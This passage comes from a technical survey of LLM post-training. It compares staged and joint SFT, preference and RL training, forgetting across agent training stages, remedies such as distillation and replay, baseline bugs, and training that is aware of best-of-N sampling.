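The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer, and the second raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one's. ASFT scores the two answers separately, and its preference term simplifies to $-\log \pi(y_w) - \log(1 - \pi(y_l))$, which already contains the SFT loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra SFT term was redundant, and that it would be better to do SFT first and then use only the preference term.

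They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same dataset for SFT and preference training so that the extra stage would not add new information. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

| Training | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage with both terms | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT, then both terms | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |

For comparison, SFT alone scored 6.7, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4. Splitting training into two stages raised ORPO's score by more than nine points, enough to catch up with DPO, and ASFT's by about two. Both methods did worse in two stages than in one if the SFT term stayed in the loss, so the extra stage alone does not explain the gains.

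The one-stage runs included both one and two passes over the data, so a shorter training budget does not explain their lower scores. They may still have fallen short of the best joint result, because the largest of the four $\lambda$ values searched worked best, and an even larger weight on preferences might have helped. A single run also has to use one learning rate for both terms. The best rate for one-stage ORPO was 20 times the best rate for its preference term after SFT. Training in stages allowed large steps while the model learned to answer instructions and small ones while it learned preferences between answers.

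This difference in learning rates may partly explain why the result differs from that of Fernando and colleagues, whose staged training used one rate throughout and did worse than joint training. The data also differed. Fernando and colleagues took their SFT demonstrations from GPT-4 and their preference pairs from another source, so continuing SFT alongside DPO added information that the preference data lacked. In the ORPO experiment, the SFT term only repeated the preferred answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues also evaluated only the final answers, not the SFT loss.

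The separate SFT stage can be small. In another experiment with eight preference methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data from 1% to 100% of a set of about 208,000 conversations. With 5–10% of the data, the models reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. The first stage seems to act mainly as a curriculum. Research on reasoning models has produced other single-stage methods, which use RL instead of preference pairs.

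### Forgetting over four stages

Agents need many skills, which developers train in different environments, so experiments with only two stages may underestimate the problem for them. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four stages and tested every skill after each one. The stages were mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop with up to 15 tools, and following exact instructions. All four used RL, and the search and shop stages began with SFT to teach the model how to call tools.

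| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | Shop (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shop | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Mathematics training improved search before the model had any search training, and search training did little harm to mathematics. The shop stage then removed nearly all the gains in both. Search recovered from 14.6 to 33.5 in the final stage, which trained only instruction following. The model must therefore have kept much of its search ability through the shop stage, so a low score after a later stage does not mean that the earlier skill has disappeared from the parameters.

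Wang and colleagues also took solutions to AIME problems that the model had written after the mathematics stage and recorded each later model's most likely next token at every position. At the 95% of positions where the mathematics model had been confident, the final model made the same choice 99.7% of the time. At the remaining positions, it agreed only 67% of the time. Overall, about 98% of the choices stayed the same, but the AIME score fell from 25.8 to 10.2. A long solution contains many uncertain steps, and one bad choice can make its answer wrong.

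Wang and colleagues trained a separate expert from the base model for each task. These experts scored 25.8 in mathematics, 49.9 in search, 33.2 in the shop and 86.2 in instruction following. The final staged model scored about 16 points lower in both mathematics and search, and less than 4 points lower in each of the other two tasks. These gaps don't measure the loss from staging, since perhaps no single model of this size could match all four experts. Wang and colleagues did not run RL on the four tasks together, which would have been the most direct comparison. They also used only one base model and one order of stages.

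### Repairs that keep the stages

A developer who cannot afford joint training may still be able to recover lost skills. The remedy that Wang and colleagues developed is a form of distillation that uses saved copies of the model as teachers. It adds a fifth stage, which starts from the final model and works as follows:

1. The developer draws prompts from all four tasks in equal proportions.
2. The current model writes its own answer, using tools where the task requires them.
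3. The copy saved at the end of that task's stage gives its probabilities for each token of the answer.
4. Training moves the current model's probabilities towards those of the saved copy.

The basic loss is the KL divergence of the current model from the teacher, averaged over the current model's answers. In an earlier test on search, training with this loss alone collapsed, and the model produced endless answers that scored zero. The teacher is often uncertain which search to try next, and Wang and colleagues argue that this loss pushes the model towards one option and away from the rest. Where the teacher is uncertain, they therefore add the reverse divergence, which penalises the model for assigning too little probability to any of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

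The table compares this remedy with others from the same experiments.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final staged model | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With distillation from saved copies | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With replay of the experts' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four saved copies | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
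| Shared model with separate adapters | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation recovered most of the lost mathematics and search ability, with little change elsewhere. It worked because the extra stage covered every task, which in effect made it a short joint stage at the end of a staged pipeline. When Wang and colleagues distilled only the search teacher into the model from the end of the shop stage, its search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4 but its shop score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. They describe the shop ability as largely preserved, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than half.

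Replay, an older remedy, mixes data from earlier stages into a later one. Ouyang and colleagues did this when they added pretraining updates to RL. In the softmax model, replay can remove the staging loss completely. If a share $\lambda$ of the steps in the SFT stage are DPO steps, chosen at random, that stage is ALRIGHT starting from the DPO model, and the convergence theorem holds from any starting point. The share of old data must match the weight the developer gives the old objective. A smaller share leads to a different compromise, however long training lasts.

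Replay requires the developer to keep the old data and, for agents, the environments and the programs that calculate rewards. Wang and colleagues tested a version that needs only text. They pooled successful answers from the four experts, removed near-duplicates, and used SFT to train the final staged model on the rest. This gave the best search score of the methods that keep a single set of parameters, but instruction following fell by 31 points. Instruction following supplied more of the pooled answers than any other task, so a lack of examples cannot explain the fall. SFT also changed the parameters much more than distillation did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such large changes can overwrite existing skills.

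They also trained the base model directly on the same kind of pooled answers, which is the closest they came to joint training. It scored 20.0 in mathematics, 48.0 in search, 10.1 in the shop and 57.3 in instruction following. The version that had first gone through the four stages did much better in the shop, at 22.3, and about as well in mathematics and search. Training in stages first helped here, although it took far more computation.

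Weight averaging needs no further training. The developer takes a weighted average of each parameter across several saved copies of the model. In Fernando and colleagues' one-parameter example, $\theta$ is −17.4 after DPO and 7.3 after SFT, and the average, −5.1, is almost exactly the best compromise. This result depends on the two stages overshooting the compromise by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions.

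In a large network, averaging the weights of two good models may produce a model that isn't good at anything. Wang and colleagues' average improved on the final staged model in mathematics and search but lost 18 points in the shop and 10 in instruction following. Giving one copy a much larger share of the average usually raised the score for that copy's task and lowered others, so changing the proportions did not remove the losses.

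The last row of the table comes from a different design, which avoids overwriting altogether. Wang and colleagues froze the model trained on the experts' answers and used RL to train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, for each task. The system selects an adapter based on its environment. The system nearly matched the separate experts in search, the shop and instruction following, and came within five points of them in mathematics. They have not tested it on work where the environment is ambiguous or where one task needs several skills at once.

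## Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a reasoning model on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then run reinforcement learning (RL) with a program that checks its answers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, point out that companies often assign the two stages to separate teams, each trying to improve its own scores. An SFT team that hands over its most accurate model assumes that this model will also be the best after RL. If it isn't, the team has chosen the wrong starting point, much as choosing by the ideal score favoured design A over design B.

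### Tuning the first stage to its own score

Kang and colleagues tested the assumption on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the SFT stage and followed it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL algorithm. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, in this case 16, and training makes answers more likely if their reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. They measured performance at each stage by average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

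In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RL. The two scores tended to rise together, but the best model after SFT was usually not the best one after RL.

Repeating the same examples could raise accuracy after SFT without improving the final model. Eight passes over a dataset took four times the computation of two passes and gave higher accuracy after SFT, but lower accuracy after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four passes, while its accuracy after RL levelled off after two. With Qwen3-4B, extra passes lowered accuracy after RL, although every SFT model was far more accurate than the base model before RL. In some cases, a model that went through SFT ended up substantially worse than one that went straight to RL.

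For the same amount of SFT computation, two passes over half of the examples usually gave better scores than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Moderate repetition helped both stages, and the scores before and after RL diverged only when it continued for longer, so the answer is not simply to do less SFT.

Choosing short examples had a similar effect. Accuracy after SFT rose faster than with randomly chosen examples, because short solutions resemble what the model already writes and it learns them quickly. After RL, however, the models trained on short examples were clearly less accurate than those trained on randomly chosen ones. Some methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples because they are natural for the model or easy to learn.

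In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that SFT can teach new ways of reasoning but lower a model's accuracy on problems unlike its training data. RL can reverse some of this decline, but not all of it if the model has badly overfitted the SFT data. In artificial reasoning tasks, models generalised to unfamiliar problems after RL if SFT had taught them separate basic skills, but generalised poorly if SFT had used complete solutions.

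Kang and colleagues show that a developer can keep both stages and still get a better final model by choosing the SFT model according to how well it is likely to perform after RL. They did not include a joint run for comparison, so their results do not measure how much performance is lost by training in stages.

### Predicting the final score

Each RL run took up to five days on a machine with eight graphics cards, so Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that a developer could make straight after SFT, without having to run RL on every candidate.

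One such measurement is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Kang and colleagues used $n = 256$ and $k = 64$. A problem that the model solves in 4 of 256 attempts scores 1.6% on ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, but 69% on pass@64.

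Pass@64 predicts the result of RL better than pass@1 does because GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose one SFT model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%, and RL cannot improve it, because all the answers in any group get the same reward. Another model solves every problem 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is lower, but its pass@64 is practically 100%. Nearly every group of 16 answers from this model contains both right and wrong ones, so GRPO can learn from every problem.

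The other measurement is the SFT loss on held-out solutions, meaning those not seen in training. As SFT repeats its examples, the model starts to memorise them and assigns less probability to other valid solutions, so the held-out loss rises even while benchmark accuracy is still improving. Kang and colleagues found that models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL, probably because RL can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes writes it.

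The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT models by their accuracy after RL. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
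| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss cannot rank models trained on different kinds of examples, because it also depends on how closely the held-out solutions resemble each model's training data. But when the number of training examples and passes over them varied for Mistral-NeMo-12B, held-out loss explained 79% of the variation in final scores, compared with 57% for pass@64 and 29% for pass@1.

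Each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. Kang and colleagues excluded Qwen3 from this test because most of its final scores were close together regardless of the SFT stage. They also studied only mathematics and used only GRPO.

### Too much pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a similar problem one stage earlier. Longer pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning or after fine-tuning to handle images. The proposed mechanism is "progressive sensitivity", meaning that later changes to the parameters do more damage the longer pretraining lasts. A mathematical analysis of a linear model shows how this sensitivity can grow as the model learns features one after another, until further pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

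A developer who chose between base models by their own scores could therefore pick the wrong one. A base model can have all the abilities it needs, but its performance may have become too sensitive to changes in its parameters. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the SFT model probably lost some of the variety in its answers.

### Optimising the first stage through the second

Instead of predicting how RL will turn out, a developer could in principle choose the first stage by its effect on the final result. If $w$ stands for the choices made in the first stage and $\theta^*(w)$ for the parameters that the second stage then reaches, the problem is

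$$\max_w \; F(\theta^*(w))$$

This is a bilevel problem, because evaluating any $w$ requires solving another optimisation problem first. Trying several SFT models and running RL on each is a crude way to solve it. A more direct way is to calculate how a small change in $w$ affects the outcome of RL, but this normally requires second derivatives, which take too much compute for a large language model.

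Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, developed a cheaper approximation called BRIDGE. It adds an adapter with parameters $w$ to the model's main parameters $\theta$. The formal problem is

$$\max_w \; J_{\text{SFT}}(w, \theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w)$$

Here $J_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average log-probability of the expert solutions, and $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the average reward minus a KL penalty. BRIDGE does not run RL to completion for each $w$. It trains everything together and penalises $\theta$ for falling short of the best RL result. Each round has three updates:

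1. The main parameters $\theta$ take a step that combines the SFT and RL gradients, with weights $1 - \lambda$ and $\lambda$.
2. A separate copy of the main parameters, $\hat\theta$, takes a step using the RL gradient alone.
3. The adapter $w$ takes a step that increases

$$(1 - \lambda)\, J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\,\big[J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the "cooperative gain", the amount by which the model trained on both signals outperforms the copy trained on RL alone. The adapter therefore learns to make the expert solutions useful for earning reward. After training, the developer merges the adapter into the main parameters, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

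The upper-level objective in the formal problem is the SFT objective, not the reward. The finished model uses the sum of $\theta$ and $w$, so unrestricted main parameters could cancel any change in the adapter. The adapter therefore cannot raise the best attainable value of $J_{\text{RL}}$. If RL optimised perfectly, the adapter could only help choose between equally good models, favouring one that gives the expert solutions more probability. Any improvement in reward has to come from the adapter making the search easier.

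Chen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems with expert solutions from DeepSeek-R1. BRIDGE had the highest average accuracy across five benchmarks for each model: 36.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, 24.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 49.9% for Qwen3-8B. They report that accuracy improved by over three points on average and that training took less time than SFT followed by RL.

In an early comparison, a model trained on the sum of the SFT and RL objectives, with fixed equal weights, earned less reward than one trained by RL alone. The staged model started with a lead from SFT, but the lead shrank as RL continued. Chen and colleagues conclude that some SFT updates work against the reward, so a joint method has to be selective about them.

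### Mixing demonstrations into RL

Other single-stage methods add demonstrations so that the model can learn even when all its own answers fail. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these methods, which differ in when and how they use demonstrations.

LUFFY puts an expert's solution into the same GRPO group as the model's own answers. Even if all the model's answers are wrong, the expert's solution is right, so the rewards differ and training can continue. The expert's solution comes from another model, however, and a standard correction for this would weight each token's gradient by the probability $\pi$ that the model being trained gives it. The tokens it most needs to learn would then hardly count. LUFFY replaces $\pi$ in the objective with

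$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + \lambda}$$

which changes the weight on the gradient from $\pi$ to $\lambda\pi/(\pi + \lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.090 and one with probability 0.01 gets 0.083. Under the standard correction, the likely token would count 90 times as much.

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the SFT and RL losses together in every batch. They found that SFT shifts the model's probabilities broadly, while RL makes finer and more selective changes, so they adjust the balance between the losses using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Compared with RL without any SFT, they report gains of 9.0% on five mathematics benchmarks and 10.9% on three tests in other areas. These figures do not compare SRFT with the staged pipeline.

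HPT applies SFT to an expert's solution if all the model's answers to a problem fail, and otherwise applies GRPO. ReLIFT alternates between phases of RL and phases of SFT on problems the model has not solved. Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest.

DYPO (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging SFT and RL*) is a more recent method that sorts problems in a similar way to HPT. It uses SFT when all eight of the model's answers fail, uses RL when the results are mixed, and skips problems that the model always solves. The SFT solutions come from more than one teacher model, to reduce the influence of any single teacher's habits. The share of training that used demonstrations started at 100% and settled at about 35%. DYPO thus begins as SFT and gradually adds RL, without a fixed boundary between stages.

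### Faulty baselines

The developers of these methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to errors in the baselines, including two software bugs.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a training program can split a batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients and update the parameters once. When the optimiser ran on the computer's main processor instead of the graphics card, DeepSpeed sent it only the gradients from the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, for example, the update would ignore seven eighths of the data. Training still ran and the loss still fell, so the bug was easy to miss.

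The other bug gave tokens the wrong weights. OpenRLHF, another training framework, averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 1,000 answer tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, the correct average is 1.09. Averaging the two averages gives 1.5, because each token in the smaller mini-batch counts ten times as much as each token in the larger one.

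Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each bug by repeating SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaging its scores on six benchmarks.

| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Token weights corrected | 49.1 |
| Optimiser corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |
| Independent framework (verl) | 53.8 |

The close match with verl is good evidence that the corrected version is right. The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baselines' scores. It did not affect the single-stage methods, because their developers trained them in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed.

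SRFT's baseline had a different weakness. Fu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than in the LUFFY and ReLIFT experiments, and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT, the model scored 48.3 with Fu and colleagues' settings and 53.8 with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings. The higher score reduces SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1, before any RL is added to the baseline.

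The next table compares the corrected pipeline with the five single-stage methods. All used the same set of about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics columns average six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B. "Other subjects" averages three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
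|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, staged training beat the best single-stage method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. On Llama, SFT alone already beat every single-stage method. In other subjects SRFT, a single-stage method, led by 2.6 points. RL on mathematics problems also helped in these subjects, raising the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 24.6 with SFT alone to 40.6.

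The comparison has limits. Limozin and colleagues ran their own pipeline three times but reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. Their LUFFY rerun scored 3.8 points below the published result in mathematics on Qwen, so it may understate the method's performance, although the published 50.1 is also well below the pipeline's 57.0. The published Llama scores come from runs with a simpler prompt. No one tested a single-stage method starting from a properly trained SFT model, and Limozin and colleagues say their results leave open the possibility that it would do better than either approach.

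More computation does not explain the staged pipeline's lead in mathematics. A shortened version, with 50 RL steps instead of 500 and a higher learning rate, scored 55.6 on Qwen. It used a little over half of LUFFY's computation and about two fifths of ReLIFT's.

Weak baselines may also explain the gains reported for DYPO. Zhu and colleagues report that DYPO averages 52.5 on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 47.7 for SFT followed by RL. The corrected pipeline averages 55.9 on the same benchmarks. DYPO's reported lead over staged training is larger on Qwen3-4B, 66.9 to 56.1, but no corrected baseline exists for that model.

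Limozin and colleagues did not examine BRIDGE. Chen and colleagues trained their models in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug cannot explain BRIDGE's lead. However, they limited answers to 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen wrote about 5,000 tokens per answer after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A limit of 4,000 could cut off many of these answers before they reached a result, which would disadvantage the staged baseline.

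Kang and colleagues ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which had the token-weighting bug. The DeepSpeed bug would also have affected their models if they ran the optimiser on the CPU. These bugs might have changed the size of the effects they found, but probably do not explain why accuracy before and after RL moved in opposite directions.

### Why a joint run can fall behind

Limozin and colleagues attribute the advantage of staged training to how often the model earns a reward when RL begins. After SFT, Llama started RL with a success rate of about 60% on the training problems and kept improving. Under LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Qwen started RL at over 80% after SFT, a level neither single-stage method reached.

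The effect on GRPO is easy to calculate. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

At $p = 0.01$, the model can learn from only about 8% of groups, compared with 98% at $p = 0.6$. Llama saw less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen2.5-Math, so it depends more on SFT to reach the range where RL works. This is consistent with its much larger gap between staged and single-stage training.

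The single-stage methods supply demonstrations for problems the model cannot solve, but the model has to learn basic skills from them during the same run in which RL is supposed to refine those skills. In LUFFY, each group also mixes demonstrations with the model's own failed answers. A separate SFT stage trains the model only on correct solutions and takes little compute compared with RL.

Learning rates may also be part of the explanation. In the corrected pipeline, the SFT rate was 50 times the RL rate. Zhu and colleagues trained DYPO entirely at the rate Limozin and colleagues used for RL, so its SFT updates may have been too small. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar difference between the best rates for one-stage and two-stage preference training.

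Training in separate stages may still cause a staging loss, but in the mathematics experiments any such loss was smaller than the search gap of the joint runs. Joint training might catch up if it ran for longer, as Limozin and colleagues acknowledge, or if it handled its two signals better.

### Parallel updates during pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, combined the signals in a way that avoids the conflict over learning rates. At each step, one optimiser calculates an SFT update and another an RL update, both from the same parameters. The program then applies their average. Each optimiser sets the size of its steps using its own record of past gradients, so large gradients from one objective do not distort the steps for the other.

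They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during pretraining. From each copy they ran RL alone, SFT alone, SFT followed by RL, and the parallel method, all on mathematics problems. They trained the RL and SFT runs until the scores stopped improving, whereas Limozin and colleagues compared methods after a fixed 500 steps.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on that test. With less pretraining than that, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores come from runs that succeeded.

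These results qualify the argument about frequent rewards. Bansal and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem. With groups of that size, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time gets at least one correct answer in 48% of groups, compared with 15% for groups of eight. But in a separate experiment on problems the model rarely solved, training with 5 or 64 answers per problem led to similar final accuracy. Rare rewards may therefore slow RL without always lowering its final accuracy.

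Throughout pretraining, RL alone did worse than SFT followed by RL on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap. A model four times the size, pretrained on the original text, had higher accuracy but did not gain more from RL. For a developer who plans to use RL, pretraining data can thus matter more than model size.

The parallel method had the best pass@32 at every point in pretraining, among methods that used one worked solution per problem. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, every method with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points, while parallel training and RL alone lost almost nothing. This gives developers a further reason to prefer parallel training over a separate SFT stage if their final objective includes abilities outside mathematics.

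However, parallel training had lower pass@1 than either RL alone or SFT alone. Limozin and colleagues' result in favour of staging concerns the accuracy of individual answers, so the two sets of experiments do not contradict each other. The number of worked solutions used in SFT also matters. When Bansal and colleagues trained on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each GSM8K-style problem, SFT alone beat both RL alone and SFT followed by RL on pass@32. Adding RL after this SFT stage gave the highest pass@1 but lowered pass@32, so the best procedure depended on how many answers the developer would sample in use.

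## Training for single answers and deploying with search or sampling

SFT and ordinary RL optimise the quality of one answer at a time, but many deployed systems sample several answers and choose among them. The idealised target therefore omits the sampling and selection that produce the final output.

A common procedure is best-of-N sampling, in which the system

1. draws $N$ independent answers to a prompt,
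2. scores each one with a reward model or another checker,
3. returns the answer with the highest score.

With a perfect checker, the system succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is right, so its accuracy equals pass@N. Majority voting needs no checker, because the system returns the most common final answer among several solutions written by the model. This works for short answers like those in mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes such repeated sampling from writing one longer chain of reasoning, and from search, which scores unfinished solutions to decide which to continue.

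### Two policies and a perfect checker

Suppose two policies, similar to the two SFT models compared earlier, are tested on two problems. Policy A always solves the first problem and never the second, while policy B solves each with probability 0.4 per try.

| Tries per problem | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 8 | 50% | 98.3% |

Training for one answer selects A. If A and B are the only options and the deployed system gets eight tries, the staging loss is 48.3 points.

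A policy that always solved both problems would be best for any number of tries. The conflict arises only because a constraint such as network size, a KL penalty or limited training keeps the model from reaching that policy.

The right choice also depends on how the system picks its final answer. Under majority voting with eight answers, B is right about 90% of the time if its wrong answers are all different. If its wrong answers to a problem are always the same, B is right only 29% of the time, and A is better.

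### Adjusting the reward to the procedure

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, show how to take a known procedure into account in RLHF. They start from the inference-time win rate, $W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is the probability that procedure $\mathcal{T}$, applied to the trained model, gives a better answer than the same procedure applied to the reference model, with ties counting as half. The objective is

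$$\max_\pi \; W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

They prove that ordinary RLHF reaches the solution if it uses a suitably transformed reward $\mathcal{R}$. This result alone is of little practical use, because the proof constructs $\mathcal{R}$ from the best policy, which the developer does not yet have. A second theorem gives two equations that the best policy $\pi^*$ and its reward must satisfy together:

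$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mathcal{R}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(y) = \left.\frac{\partial W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}})}{\partial \pi(y)}\right|_{\pi = \pi^*}$$

The second equation sets an answer's reward to the amount by which the win rate rises when the policy makes that answer slightly more likely. If the system uses single answers, this amount does not depend on the policy, so the developer can fix the reward before training the policy. With best-of-N, it does depend on the policy, because a good answer adds little if the other samples are usually just as good. The best transformation therefore depends on both the policy and the procedure.

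Solving both equations exactly for a real language model would take too much computation. Balashankar and colleagues therefore use an approximate method with three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward. For each prompt, sample answers from the reference model and replace an answer's raw score with $u$, the share of those samples that it beats.
2. Transform $u$ with a function $\Phi$ chosen for the procedure.
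3. Run ordinary RL with a KL penalty, using $\Phi(u)$ as the reward.

They took 100 samples per prompt in the first step. By their error bound, there is a 95% probability that all the calibrated scores for a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true values.

Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, so a developer can work out $\Phi$ without running a language model. It must satisfy

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1}\, v^{N-1}\, dv, \qquad f(u) \propto e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$$

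where $f$ is the density of the trained policy's answers over the ranks from 0 to 1, and $F(v)$ is the share of its answers ranked below $v$. One can start from the reference model, for which $F(v) = v$, and alternate between the equations. With $N = 4$, the first round gives $\frac{16}{7}(u^7 - 1)$. Moving an answer from the 90th percentile to the top then raises its reward about 26 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th. The simpler function $e^{10u}$ works almost as well for $N = 4$, and the experiments used exponential functions of this kind.

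Balashankar and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model and used a larger one as the judge. The trained model's best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries of Reddit posts than those of the best existing method. They also trained for the worst of $N$ answers, which matters when an attacker keeps sampling until the model writes something harmful. Using $-e^{-10u}$, which mainly rewards avoiding the lowest ranks, raised the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%.

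Some of these gains may come from calibration rather than from matching training to the procedure. When the system used single answers, calibration alone beat existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, but only equalled them on summaries. The summary result is therefore the clearest evidence that the transformation itself helps. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

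### Training for several attempts

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for problems with right and wrong answers. During training, a learned verifier picks one of 32 answers, and the model's reward depends on whether that answer is actually correct. With Gemma 2B, this raised best-of-32 accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 26.8% to 30.8%. A version that selected answers using the true reward raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%.

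On the HumanEval programming test, training for several attempts raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard RL lowered it to 59.8%. Balashankar and colleagues object that the method is unsuitable when the model must also keep other abilities, because it has no KL penalty.

Kang and colleagues used pass@k only to predict the results of RL, but later work trains for it directly. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give each sampled answer credit for the difference it makes to its group's result. For pass@k with right-or-wrong rewards, an answer gets credit only if it is the only correct one in its group. In groups of eight, exactly one answer is correct 39% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 12.5%, but only 9% of the time if its success rate is 40%. Under majority voting,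 an answer gets credit only if removing it could change the winner.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) get a steadier signal by sampling $n$ answers and averaging over all groups of $k$. Each correct answer receives a reward of $k/n$, and each wrong answer receives that amount multiplied by the probability that $k - 1$ randomly chosen other answers include a correct one.

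Suppose $n = 8$ and $k = 4$. If two answers are correct, correct answers receive 0.5 and wrong ones 0.36, so training favours the correct ones. If six are correct, every group of four contains a correct answer, so all eight receive 0.5. That sample offers no further gain in pass@4, even though only 75% of its answers are correct.

The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B on MATH, in per cent.

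| Trained for | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
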